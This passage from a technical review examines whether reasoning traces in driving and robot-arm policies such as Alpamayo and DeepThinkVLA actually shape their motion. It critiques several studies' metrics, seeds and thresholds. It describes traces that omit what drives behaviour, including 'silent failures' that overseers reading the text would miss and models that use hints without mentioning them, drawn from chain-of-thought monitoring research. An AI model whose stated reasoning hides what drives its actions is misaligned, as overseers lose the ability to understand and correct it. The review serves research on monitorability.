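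Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the program's random draws, avoids most of this burden. If both runs start from the same noise, the difference between their paths comes from the edit. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the seed in their self-splice control.

A single fixed seed is still not enough. The decoder might produce a path to the left of an obstacle from one starting point and a path to the right from a slightly different one. Near the boundary between such starting points, even a changed comma could move the path by several meters. Experimenters therefore need many matched pairs, each with its own seed, and a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase, for comparison. Manalu and colleagues used three seeds per scene and paired every edit with a paraphrase under the same seed.

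Setting the seed once at the start of a run may also fail to fix the decoder's noise. Programs often draw all their random numbers from one stream, so a longer trace uses up more of them and the decoder starts from different noise, even with the same seed. This could affect the main finding of *Lost in Fog*. When degraded images changed the trace, the path moved 5.3 times as far as when the trace stayed the same (21.8 versus 4.1 meters on the summed measure). Priyadershi and Frtunikj take this as evidence that a changed trace can warn of an unreliable path, though they acknowledge the link is a correlation.

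They reset the seed before every run. If the text and the decoder's noise were drawn from the same random stream, a change in the trace's length would change the noise and make the path jump, even if the decoder ignored the text. With the mildest image noise, average displacement error against the recording rose by 0.01 meters, but the trace changed in 18.1% of scenes and the path moved by more than five meters in 18.8%. Either shared random numbers or a real influence of the text would produce this pattern. Giving the decoder a separate seed would show which explanation is right.

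Researchers sometimes divide a shift by its spread to get a standardized effect size, which measures how easy the shift is to detect, not how far the car moved. Nguyen and colleagues report an effect size of −1.08 when they told Alpamayo R1 to stop for a car and −1.04 for v1.5, although the shifts were 0.07 and 0.39 meters. The R1 figure uses averages for each seed, which vary less than the individual steps that the v1.5 figure appears to use.

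### One phrase fits many motions

Even a trace that fully determines the decision leaves most of the motion unspecified. A car traveling at 10 meters per second could respond to "slow down" by slowing to 8.9 meters per second over 6.4 seconds, covering about 60 meters. It could also brake at 4 meters per second squared and stop after 12.5 meters. Both motions are consistent with "slow down", but they end about 48 meters apart.

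The text in Alpamayo's training traces is coarser than the path. NVIDIA's annotators label each sample with at most one of seven decisions about speed, such as yielding or following the car in front, and at most one of eight about lateral movement, such as a lane change or a turn. This allows 72 combinations if "none" is an option for both. The path consists of 128 numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each waypoint. A single decision to change lanes left can cover steering left, steering briefly right to straighten the car, and then going straight, often with some gentle acceleration.

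Manalu and colleagues consider the coupling in Alpamayo v1.5 weak because their most effective edit had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But the cameras also show where the lane goes and how far away the obstacles are, and one sentence cannot replace all of that. A policy that follows its written decision closely and takes everything else from the image could produce the same result.

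A fairer test measures only the aspects of motion that the trace specifies. For "slow down", it should measure speed and ignore steering. Some phrases can't be checked from the car's path alone. Whether a car keeps its distance, for example, also depends on how the car in front moves. When Yu and colleagues had language models judge whether paths matched traces, one judge rejected a path for "keep distance to the lead vehicle" because the car sped up from 9.26 to 10.21 meters per second, but the human annotators accepted it.

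### A trace can describe a later moment

Timing can make a correct trace look wrong. Suppose a car is driving at 10 meters per second toward a red light 70 meters away, and its trace includes "stop for the red light". Comfortable braking at 2 meters per second squared takes 25 meters, so the car can wait 4.5 seconds before braking. If it does, it is still moving at 6.2 meters per second at the end of the 6.4-second path. The trace may well have caused the braking, but the path contains no stop. The opposite mismatch appears later, when the car has almost stopped but its trace is still about slowing down.

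Training encourages the written trace to match the motion only at certain moments. For sudden events, NVIDIA's annotators usually write the trace for a moment about half a second before the driver acts. On the road, the policy generates a new trace at every planning step, including long before and during the maneuver. Robot arms have the same problem on a smaller scale, because one step of a written plan usually spans many action chunks.

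One remedy is to compare a trace with several consecutive plans. Yu and colleagues tried this on 92 planning steps, using a small language model to flag mismatches. Requiring two flags in a row raised the share of flags that agreed with human labels from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of real mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

### Turning words into limits on motion

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran the policy Alpamayo R1 on 100 recorded driving clips with three random seeds each, for 300 runs. A program searched each reasoning trace for words that name an action, then checked the predicted path against a limit.

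| Stated action | Limit on the path |
|---|---|
| Stop | final speed below 0.5 m/s |
| Slow down | speed falls by more than 1.0 |
| Turn left or right | moves more than 1.0 m sideways in that direction |

The paper gives the second limit in meters per second squared, a unit of acceleration, but the formula compares it with a change in speed, so it is unclear how hard a car had to brake to pass the test.

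Suppose a car is traveling at 8 meters per second and its trace includes "stop for the red light". It brakes at a constant 1.15 meters per second squared, so after 6.4 seconds its speed is 8 − 1.15 × 6.4 = 0.64 meters per second. It easily passes the rule for slowing down but fails the rule for stopping, even though it would come to rest about half a second later, after another 18 centimeters.

Raising the limit to 1 meter per second, the speed below which Nguyen and colleagues count a car as crawling, would let this path pass. Lowering it to 0.05 meters per second, which they use for a commanded stop, would fail even some cars waiting at a light. Yu and colleagues describe a car that crept at 0.02 to 0.06 meters per second while its trace included a stop. One of their language-model judges rejected this example because the car's speed never reached zero.

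| Path | Final speed | Limit 0.05 m/s | Limit 0.5 m/s | Limit 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at a light, creeping slightly | 0.06 m/s | not a stop | stop | stop |
| Rolls steadily over the stop line | 0.40 m/s | not a stop | stop | stop |
| Brakes from 8 m/s, as above | 0.64 m/s | not a stop | not a stop | stop |

No limit in the table classifies all three paths the way a person probably would. A rule based on final speed also marks it as a failure when a car stops at a stop sign and then drives on within the 6.4 seconds, as a driver should.

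Mayumu and colleagues found that the path met the limit in 62.1% of cases when the planned action in the trace was to stop, and in 69.0% when it was to slow down. They do not report the cars' speeds in the other 37.9% of stop cases, or results for other limits. If most of those cars were moving at 0.6 meters per second, the failures come mainly from where the limit was set, but if most were moving at 6, the path either contradicted the trace or ended before the planned stop. The speeds would be easy to compute from the existing runs.

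Agreement was 100% for lane keeping and nudging. Mayumu and colleagues suggest the contrast arises because the decoder handles sideways movement naturally but has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed. This explanation is doubtful because Alpamayo's decoder outputs both an acceleration and a curvature at every time step. The sideways result is also fragile, since Manalu and colleagues found agreement no better than chance when they scored the same model by the side on which its path ended.

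The study's average consistency, 48.3%, is lower than any of these four rates. Other actions may have scored worse, or traces without a recognized action may have counted against the model. Mayumu and colleagues also mention 78 mismatches, which would be 26% of the 300 runs if each run had at most one. The average therefore does not show that about half of the paths contradicted their traces.

Human labels give some idea of how reliable such rules are. Yu and colleagues collected 150 trace-path pairs from Alpamayo v1.5, set aside 50 whose traces were false, unsafe or incoherent, and judged the other 100 by hand. They found 26 mismatches, although most pairs had only one labeler. Their rule-based matcher caught 9 of the 26 and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 consistent pairs. The best method, which gave a language model the path's position relative to the lane, caught 21 and wrongly flagged 4.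 The matcher's vocabulary and thresholds differ from those in Mayumu and colleagues' rules, but its poor result is a reason to treat keyword rules with caution.

Mayumu and colleagues also compared the traces with the objects in the scene. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, the average of a score for objects (35.3%) and one for actions (49.6%), and count 94 runs in which the trace left out a pedestrian. These scores measure accuracy more than faithfulness. Mayumu and colleagues treat a person as relevant within 30 meters along the road and 15 meters to the side, which includes people on the sidewalk or behind the car. Many of the omissions may be appropriate, because NVIDIA trains the policy to mention only what affects the decision.

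### A table that chance can reproduce

Mayumu and colleagues tested whether the trace and the path change together by blurring the front camera images, covering 10% of their area, and running the policy again. They sorted 265 runs by whether the trace changed and whether the path changed. They call a run faithful if both changed. If the path changed but the trace did not, they call it a silent failure, because an overseer reading the text would not notice the change.

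If changes in the trace were independent of changes in the path, the expected number of runs in each group would follow from the totals. The trace changed in 226 of 265 runs and the path in 259, so the expected number of runs in which both changed is 226 × 259 / 265, or about 220.9.

| Trace | Path | Mayumu and colleagues' label | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changed | changed | faithful | 221 (83.4%) | 220.9 |
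| same | changed | silent failure | 38 (14.3%) | 38.1 |
| changed | same | reason-only shift | 5 (1.9%) | 5.1 |
| same | same | robust | 1 (0.4%) | 0.9 |

The observed numbers are almost exactly what would be expected if the trace and the path were unrelated. The two could still be related, since only six paths counted as unchanged, far too few to reveal a connection. But it would be wrong to treat the 83.4% as evidence of faithfulness or the 14.3% as evidence of a hidden danger.

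The paper does not state its threshold for counting a path as changed, but it was probably too low, because so many paths met it. A higher threshold would move runs from "faithful" to "reason-only shift" and from "silent failure" to "robust" without any change in the policy. With the degraded images, even two samples from the same input had an average spread of 0.98 meters. Mayumu and colleagues interpret this spread as a sign of uncertainty in the policy, but they give no matching figure for clean images, so it may be the decoder's normal randomness.

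The traces have the same problem, but the study includes a baseline for them. On unaltered images, the three seeds produced at least two different traces in 88 of 100 clips. In each of those clips, at least two of the three possible pairs differ, so between 59% and 88% of pairs of runs on identical images had different traces. With degraded images, the trace changed in 85.3% of runs, which falls inside that range. If the original and degraded runs used different random draws, which the paper does not specify, the blur and the covered area may have had little effect on the text.

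The label "silent failure" is also too strong when the trace describes the motion only coarsely. A trace such as "keep lane since the road is clear" can remain correct when the path shifts by half a meter within the lane. A change in both the trace and the path does not make a run faithful either, since the new path might contradict the new trace. To count as evidence of faithfulness, the path would have to change in the direction the new trace implies, and by more than it varies between random seeds.

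### A criterion that an ignored trace would meet

Mayumu and colleagues also propose a mathematical definition. They use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In this report's notation, their condition for a perfectly faithful model is

I(z; a | o) ≈ 0,

which means that once the scene *o* is known, the trace *z* provides no further information about the motion *a*. They reason that such a trace comes from the scene and is not a rationalization.

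But the mutual information is the average of log [p(a | z, o) / p(a | o)]. If the decoder ignores the trace, the two probabilities are equal and the result is exactly zero. A policy that disregards its own reasoning therefore meets the criterion perfectly, while one that follows its reasoning can fail. Suppose a car faces an obstacle with room on both sides, writes "pass left" half the time and "pass right" the other half, and always does what it wrote. The trace then supplies one bit of information about the path, so by this definition the car is unfaithful.

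As support, Mayumu and colleagues report that runs with low fidelity scores had a 34.5% higher ADE (2.28 compared with 1.69 meters). This is a correlation between the accuracy of the text and the accuracy of the path, and a difficult scene could worsen both.

Foutter and colleagues define strict faithfulness in almost the opposite way. The scene should provide no further information about the motion once the trace is known, or I(a; o | z) = 0. A policy that ignores its trace fails this test in any varied set of scenes, as it should, but so does any car that steers by both its trace and its images.

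The variation between seeds, which undermines the four-way table, could provide a better measure. For a fixed scene, the sampling of words is random, much like assignment in a clinical trial. An experimenter could generate 50 traces from the same images, decode 20 paths from each with fresh noise, and split the variation in some feature of the motion, such as final speed, into two parts:

total variance = variance between traces + average variance within traces.

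Suppose the images stay the same and the final speed has a standard deviation of 3 meters per second across all paths, but only 1 meter per second among paths that share a trace. The choice of trace then accounts for 1 − 1/9, or 89%, of the variance, and the images account for none of it. This method needs no threshold and no edited text that might be unfamiliar to the policy, and the spread within traces serves as the noise baseline. Mayumu and colleagues' study has three runs per clip, which is too few for this method.

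A high share would show that the trace influences the motion, but the influence might come from the trace's length or an irrelevant word, as with ORION. To test whether the trace's meaning matters, the experimenter could group traces by the decision they contain and compare the paths decoded from them on the same images. If it does, paths from traces with a decision to stop should end at lower speeds than paths from traces with a decision to hold speed.

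## Whether physical consequences make faithfulness easier to verify

When a language model answers a question, nothing outside its text shows why it chose that answer, but a robot's motion has consequences that cameras, joint sensors and simulators can record. Researchers can compare a reasoning trace with those records, though they have to rule out physical causes of a mismatch, such as a gripper that slips.

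### What the physical world adds

Many statements in a robot's trace can be checked against facts outside the model. If a driving policy writes that the light is red and the car should stop, a camera can confirm the color and the wheel speeds will show whether the car stops. A simulator allows the same checks for a robot arm, since it tracks the exact position of every object and finger. Yu and colleagues use such checks to compare a policy's words with its motion while it is running, whereas earlier driving studies mostly made this comparison during evaluation or training.

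Experimenters can also change the scene without changing the policy. In a simulator, they can replay the same moment with and without a pedestrian and check whether both the trace and the path change.

Closed-loop driving can also make a small influence visible. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted an order to stop, the planned path was only 39 centimeters shorter, but the gap grew to 20 meters after six seconds. Influences on steering may not build up like this, because the policy can use the lane to correct the car's position. Suppose inserted text pushes a car 5 centimeters to the left at every planning step, and the policy corrects a fifth of the offset each time. The car will settle 25 centimeters off center, where the push and the correction cancel. But road markings don't show how far along the road the car should be, so a slower car keeps falling behind.

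### Correcting a car's reasoning as it drives

Karnik and colleagues used closed-loop driving to test whether better reasoning leads to better motion. They trained a separate model to estimate, from the camera images and an unfinished reasoning trace, the probability that the finished trace would be correct. Its training labels came from Claude Opus 5, which judged whether each trace described the scene accurately and proposed a suitable maneuver.

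When the estimated probability falls below a threshold, the system considers the ten most probable next tokens and changes their probabilities to

p′(w) ∝ p(w) × exp(β × (g(w) − ḡ)).

Here p(w) is the policy's own probability for token w, g(w) is the predicted log-odds of a correct trace if w comes next, and ḡ is the average of g over the ten candidates. The constant β sets the strength of the correction. The driving policy, Alpamayo v1.5, is otherwise unchanged and generates its path from the corrected text.

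On 730 traces, the share that Claude judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. Karnik and colleagues then ran 888 recorded scenes (clips) in a simulator. They also reported results for 300 hard clips, on which the uncorrected policy had strayed more than 30 meters from the recorded drive. The comparison method, best-of-4, generates four complete traces and uses the one with the highest predicted correctness.

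| Measure | Uncorrected | Best-of-4 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces judged correct | 75.9% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| Collisions, 300 hard clips | 15.33% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| Collisions, all 888 clips | 16.22% | 16.33% | 15.32% |
| Maximum distance from recorded drive, all clips | 28.04 m | 27.02 m | 26.38 m |

On the hard clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32, a statistically significant drop. On all 888 clips, they fell from 144 to 136, which was not significant. Collisions on the other 588 clips therefore rose from 98 to 104. The hard clips counted as hard because the car drifted far from the recorded drive, but the uncorrected policy collided slightly less often on them than on the others.

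Choosing clips where the uncorrected policy did badly also favors any second attempt, because some of those runs were probably bad by chance. Best-of-4 provides a partial check, since it was tested on the same clips and still had 46 collisions. But it also raised the share of correct traces by 10 percentage points, so collisions do not fall steadily as reasoning improves.

The smaller distance from the recorded drive on all clips is better evidence that the text affects the driving, because only the text differed between the conditions and the improvement was significant without selecting clips. This is a substitution test over whole drives, and its result agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that v1.5 responds to inserted commands.

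### How much the car slows after a braking statement

Karnik and colleagues also looked for braking words, such as "stop" and "yield", and measured how the car's speed changed over the next second. On the hard clips, correction raised the number of braking statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the reported total speed change went from −8.4 to −24.0 meters per second. They take this as evidence that the car acts on its stated intentions.

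Dividing the totals by the number of statements gives an average slowdown of 0.003 meters per second per statement without correction and 0.004 with it. Gentle braking at 1 meter per second squared would reduce the speed by about 1 meter per second over that time. The measure should exaggerate slowing, because it compares the speed at the statement with the lowest of three later readings. Taken at face value, the figures show that the car hardly slowed after a typical braking statement.

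The totals are so small that they may be averages per clip, although the paper does not describe them that way. In that case, the car slowed by about 0.9 meters per second per statement without correction and 1.2 with it, which would be ordinary braking. Either way, the total nearly tripled mainly because there were 2.2 times as many statements, while the slowdown per statement grew by only about a quarter.

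The car's average excess over the recorded driver's speed also fell, from 2.57 to 2.27 meters per second. The corrected car may therefore have done better simply because its text contained more braking statements. Inserting the same number of braking statements at random moments would show whether having the right reasons also mattered.

### When motion shapes the words

Because the policy writes a new trace at every step, the robot's motion also affects the trace. Suppose a car is slowing only because the policy is continuing its recent motion. The next images show the car slowing near a junction, so the policy writes "slow down for the junction". A second later the car is slower still, and the text seems to have caused this even though it did not. ORION is a real case in which agreement between text and motion is high but the motion does not respond to the text's meaning.

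Feedback can also hide that a policy disregards its trace. A policy might write that the arm is holding a pot when the gripper is empty. If the decoder responds to the image instead and closes the gripper on the pot, the next trace will be correct and the attempt will succeed. Similarly, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Encoded but Not in Control* that successful execution cannot show whether a policy followed its instructions or inferred the task from the scene.

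### Grasp in words, open fingers in fact

On robot arms, Karnik and colleagues compared written intentions with finger positions from the simulator. They searched DeepThinkVLA's traces for words about grasping or releasing and found them in 81% of the traces. They counted an intention as followed if the fingers moved more than 2 millimeters in the stated direction during the next action chunk, which lasts ten time steps.

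| Finger motion in the next chunk | Uncorrected traces | Corrected traces |
|---|---|---|
| In the stated direction | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| In the opposite direction | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| None above 2 mm | 76.1% | about 76% |

The 9.0% is weak evidence that the traces are unfaithful, because the time window is too short. An attempt can last between 220 and 620 steps, depending on the suite, and a policy may write "grasp the bowl" several chunks before the arm reaches it. Suppose an attempt takes 20 chunks, the fingers close once and open once, and 16 of the traces state an intention. Even if the arm did everything the traces described, only 2 of the 16 intentions, or 12.5%, would count as followed.

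A longer window would cause the opposite problem. An arm that moves objects will eventually close and open its fingers, so given enough time, every intention would appear to be followed. A fairer analysis would try several windows and compare each result with the rate when traces are randomly reassigned to other moments.

The 14.9% is harder to explain by timing. After text about releasing, the fingers closed 23.7% of the time and opened 8.7% of the time. Some of these cases may come from the word search, since a trace can mention a release that belongs to a later step. Others occur because the trace is wrong about how far the task has progressed. According to the trace in one printed example, the policy was grasping the cream cheese and should place it in the bowl, but the arm was still approaching. Correcting this trace hardly changed the motion.

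Correction raised the share of traces with an accurate written grasp state from 69.3% to 90.2%. The traces also agreed better with finger motion, but the fingers moved about as often as before (24.4% of the time, compared with 23.9%), and task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The simplest explanation is that the traces became better descriptions of what the arm was going to do anyway. Correction changed the outcome of 145 of the 1,509 attempts, but 68 went from failure to success and 77 from success to failure, as one would expect from a random disturbance. This fits the substitution experiment on the same policy, where changing the meaning of a trace had no reliable effect.

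### Checking every link

A stricter form of agreement covers the reasoning as well as the final command. Foutter and colleagues check five links in their driving policy's output, and a trace passes only if all five are consistent. They trained a vision-language model, Pinocchio, on labels from Google's Gemini to judge the links, then rewarded the policy for passing Pinocchio's checks. The table shows results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, with Gemini as the judge. All three policies first learned by imitation from American data.

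| Consistent link | Imitation only | Rewarded for path accuracy | Rewarded for path and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification and command | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Command and motion | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification and motion | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |
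| ADE from recorded drive | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.32 m |

The first two columns show that a higher score can have more than one explanation. The second policy received no reward for consistency, but its commands matched its motion 13.5 points more often than the first policy's. It may have learned to follow its text more closely, or it may only have become better at driving, so that sensible text and sensible motion coincided more often.

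Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for their strict definition of faithfulness, under which each stage of the trace depends only on the one before it. Their argument assumes a perfect judge. If the description produces the justification, the justification produces the command and the command produces the motion, each neighboring pair will be consistent. The justification and the motion will also be consistent, because the justification affects the motion only through the command. All five links therefore pass. Consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness, however, because a policy that bypasses its trace can also pass.

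The first half of the proof assumes that each stage follows sensibly from the last. If a car brakes because its trace mentions a pedestrian who isn't there, the trace caused the motion, but the check fails because the trace doesn't match the scene. A policy that turned left whenever it wrote "right" would also fail, although its motion depended entirely on its text. A failed check may therefore mean that the policy perceives or reasons badly, not that its text has no effect on its motion.

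### Putting a hazard in the road

To test whether reasoning and motion respond together, Foutter and colleagues took 66 German scenes and used Gemini to edit in a hazard, such as a fire, a falling cyclist or a car driving the wrong way. Gemini then judged whether the reasoning trace responded to the hazard, whether the path did, and whether the policy both recognized the hazard and changed its path because of it. On the last measure, they report 7.6% for their policy and 4.6% for Alpamayo v1.5.

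The percentages correspond to 5 of 66 scenes and, apparently, 3 of 65. The improvement is two scenes, which could easily be chance. The last column of the table gives the number of scenes in which the trace and the path would both respond if they were unrelated.

| Policy | Trace responds | Path responds | Both, for the right reason | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for path and consistency | 12 | 21 | 5 | 3.8 |
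| Rewarded for path and reasoning like an expert's | 6 | 14 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Rewarded for path accuracy | 11 | 16 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Alpamayo v1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1.7 |

For every policy, the trace and the path both responded to the hazard only slightly more often than expected by chance. The consistency-trained policy's path responded in 21 scenes and its trace in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path changed appropriately while the trace missed the hazard. An overseer reading the trace in those scenes would not have known why the car was braking or swerving. Foutter and colleagues caution that none of the policies had trained on generated images and treat the results as a rough indication. The test was also open-loop, so it could not show whether a car that missed the hazard at first would have responded a moment later.

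Editing scenes is slow even when no real car is involved. Manalu and colleagues needed 1,332 outlines across cameras and time steps to erase 157 objects for Alpamayo v1.5, and people then reviewed and corrected those outlines. The researchers discarded a scene if any trace of the object remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's taillights. On a real road, an experimenter cannot send a pedestrian in front of a moving car or replay the same moment without the pedestrian. Robot arms are safer to experiment on, but someone has to reset the objects after every attempt, and their positions are never exactly the same.

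### Describing the change in words

Chembu and colleagues described each change to the scene in words instead of editing images. Their September 2026 benchmark, *CausalDriveBench*, has 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes in Boston and Singapore. One question might ask whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. For 1,000 of the questions, a planning program produced a reference path for the altered scene, and the researchers compared it with the path each policy planned when given the same premise.

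Most policies barely reacted. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, SimLingo's in 80.4% and Alpamayo v1.5's in 34.0%. WiseAD, an older and smaller driving policy, did best. It made a suitable change in 48.7% of cases, although it answered only 39.4% of the questions correctly.

An unchanged path is ambiguous because the images still show the original scene. If the light is red in the hypothetical question but green in the images, a policy that relies on the images will keep driving, as a car on a real road should. The test therefore measures whether a policy can plan for an imagined scene, but it shows little about whether the policy's own trace guides its ordinary driving.

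The correlation between question accuracy and path error was −0.1, which Chembu and colleagues take as evidence that language and planning are separate. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, wide enough to include a fairly strong relationship. Even a perfect correlation would only show that models good at one task are good at the other, not that any model's answers cause its paths.

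They also replaced the reasoning of four models in one scene, where a car was accelerating through a green light. Alpamayo v1.5 received five different traces, including orders to brake at once and to turn left. Its plotted path did not visibly change, even when they hid the camera images and the car's past motion. This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues' results for v1.5, but the 39-centimeter change they found in the planned path could be too small to see on a plot covering tens of meters. One scene is also too little evidence to outweigh Nguyen and colleagues' repeated drives and Manalu and colleagues' 349 real-road events.

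### Unable or unfaithful?

A robot may fail to do what it has written because the movement is too difficult, whereas a chat model that has reasoned its way to option B can always write "B". Wu and colleagues found that even with a correct plan, the arm sometimes grasped imprecisely and sometimes carried out a different step altogether. They include both kinds of failure in their "faithfulness gap", although an imprecise grasp need not mean that the policy ignored its plan.

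One method simulates several candidate motions and picks one that fulfills the plan, which can help distinguish a policy that can't carry out its plan from one that can but doesn't do so reliably. Going from one candidate to ten raised success by 15 percentage points on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. Where the extra candidates made the difference, the policy could carry out its plan but didn't do so reliably. When none of the candidates works, either the policy lacks the skill or the plan has too little influence on the motion.

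The objects that the candidate motions reach for would help distinguish these explanations. If the plan is to pick up the soup and all ten motions reach for the soup but drop it, the policy is clumsy. If most of them pick up the cream cheese cleanly, the policy has the skill to grasp objects, but it may be ignoring the word "soup" or mistaking the cream cheese for soup. Changing "soup" to "milk" in the plan would separate those two cases, because a policy that uses the word should then change its target.

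When a robot policy is scored only on success, poor execution can look like a failure to follow language. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) scores separately whether a policy attempts the right thing and whether it succeeds. Most policies built on vision-language models attempted the right thing in 80% to 100% of cases, even in unfamiliar conditions where their success rates dropped sharply. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) isolates decisions more directly by letting a model move simulated objects along a path it chooses, without using the arm. The model did much better this way, which means that many of its failures with the arm came from execution.

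*HINT* (2026) compares two sorting tasks in identical scenes and finds that the policy had learned where and how to move but did not reliably use language to choose the target. When the language conflicted with what it had learned from images, the policy usually followed the latter.

A useful control for reasoning traces is to test whether the same policy can perform the written step when it is the only sensible action in the scene. If the written step is to pick up the soup, and the arm does so when the soup is alone on the table but takes the cream cheese when both are there, the error is not due to a lack of physical skill. The experimenter can exclude steps the policy cannot perform even in the easy scene, since those failures don't measure faithfulness.

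### When a model cannot do without its trace

There is also a general argument for trusting traces when a task needs more computation than a neural network can do before it outputs the next token. The model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* compares the trace to a scratchpad, a tool for memory and planning. Even if the trace isn't meant as an explanation, a reader can learn from it because the model needs it to solve the task.

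Emmons and colleagues tested this argument on Google's models in 2025. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the test on eleven models. A simple hint gave the wrong answer directly, while a complex hint gave a rule the model had to work through to find it. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, and often did so without mentioning them. Most models used complex hints without mentioning them only about as often as expected by chance. The experiment could not rule out that some models ignored the complex hints because they could not work them out.

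Dhoot and colleagues define necessity as a model's accuracy at working out the hint with a trace minus its accuracy without one. Necessity depended on both the model and the task. Most of the models needed a trace to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from one.

The argument also has a gap, because a model can need its trace for one part of a task and still be influenced by something it never writes down. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found this in difficult medical diagnoses that the model had less than a 1% chance of getting right without a trace. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the model almost never mentioned that influence in its traces.

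This may also explain why Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The questions required more reasoning, but the hints were still easy to use without it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states formally that if a model needs its trace, the trace must carry information about the output beyond what the input provides, or I(a; z | o) > 0 in the notation used for robot policies. A trace must meet this condition to be useful to an overseer, but a trace that meets it may still omit the fact the overseer wants.

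### Which movements need words

Most movements in current tests probably don't meet the necessity condition, because policies without reasoning traces can keep a car in its lane, brake for a visible pedestrian and pick up a familiar object. Many of these skills, such as judging how firmly to grip a cup, are also hard to put into words.

DeepThinkVLA and Alpamayo also write each new trace from images and other inputs that their action decoders can use directly. The trace can therefore add computation, such as working out which object an instruction refers to, but it cannot add facts about the scene that the decoder has no access to. Chen and colleagues' real arm needed its trace to reach for unfamiliar objects but not to follow the words "left" and "right". They suspect the policy had already learned these words because they appeared often in its training instructions.

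Tasks that depend on the past are better candidates for verifying faithfulness. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) notes that in many long tasks the current image alone cannot determine the right action. *MEM* (2026) gives examples such as counting scoops of coffee, remembering which drawer a person put something in, and tracking which parts of a window are already clean. A policy that receives only the current image cannot do these tasks reliably, even if it controls the arm well.

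But a policy that needs a memory doesn't necessarily need text. The policy in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) uses video of its own past as memory. When the researchers hid one completed pick-and-place movement from the video, the policy's count fell by exactly one. When they substituted video from another attempt, the policy switched to the target in that video. These interventions show clearly what the policy relied on, but an overseer would have to inspect video to learn the same thing.

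Text is necessary if it is the policy's only record of the past. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot's memory is a short written summary of completed stages, observed failures and the next step. Suppose an arm has to add three scoops of coffee to an opaque container. It receives only the current image and a summary stating that it has added two. Changing "two" to "three" should make the arm stop, and changing it to "one" should make it add two more. If the arm responds this way, the text determines the count. The summary could still leave out why the arm moved slowly or took a detour around a cup, because the image alone could account for both.
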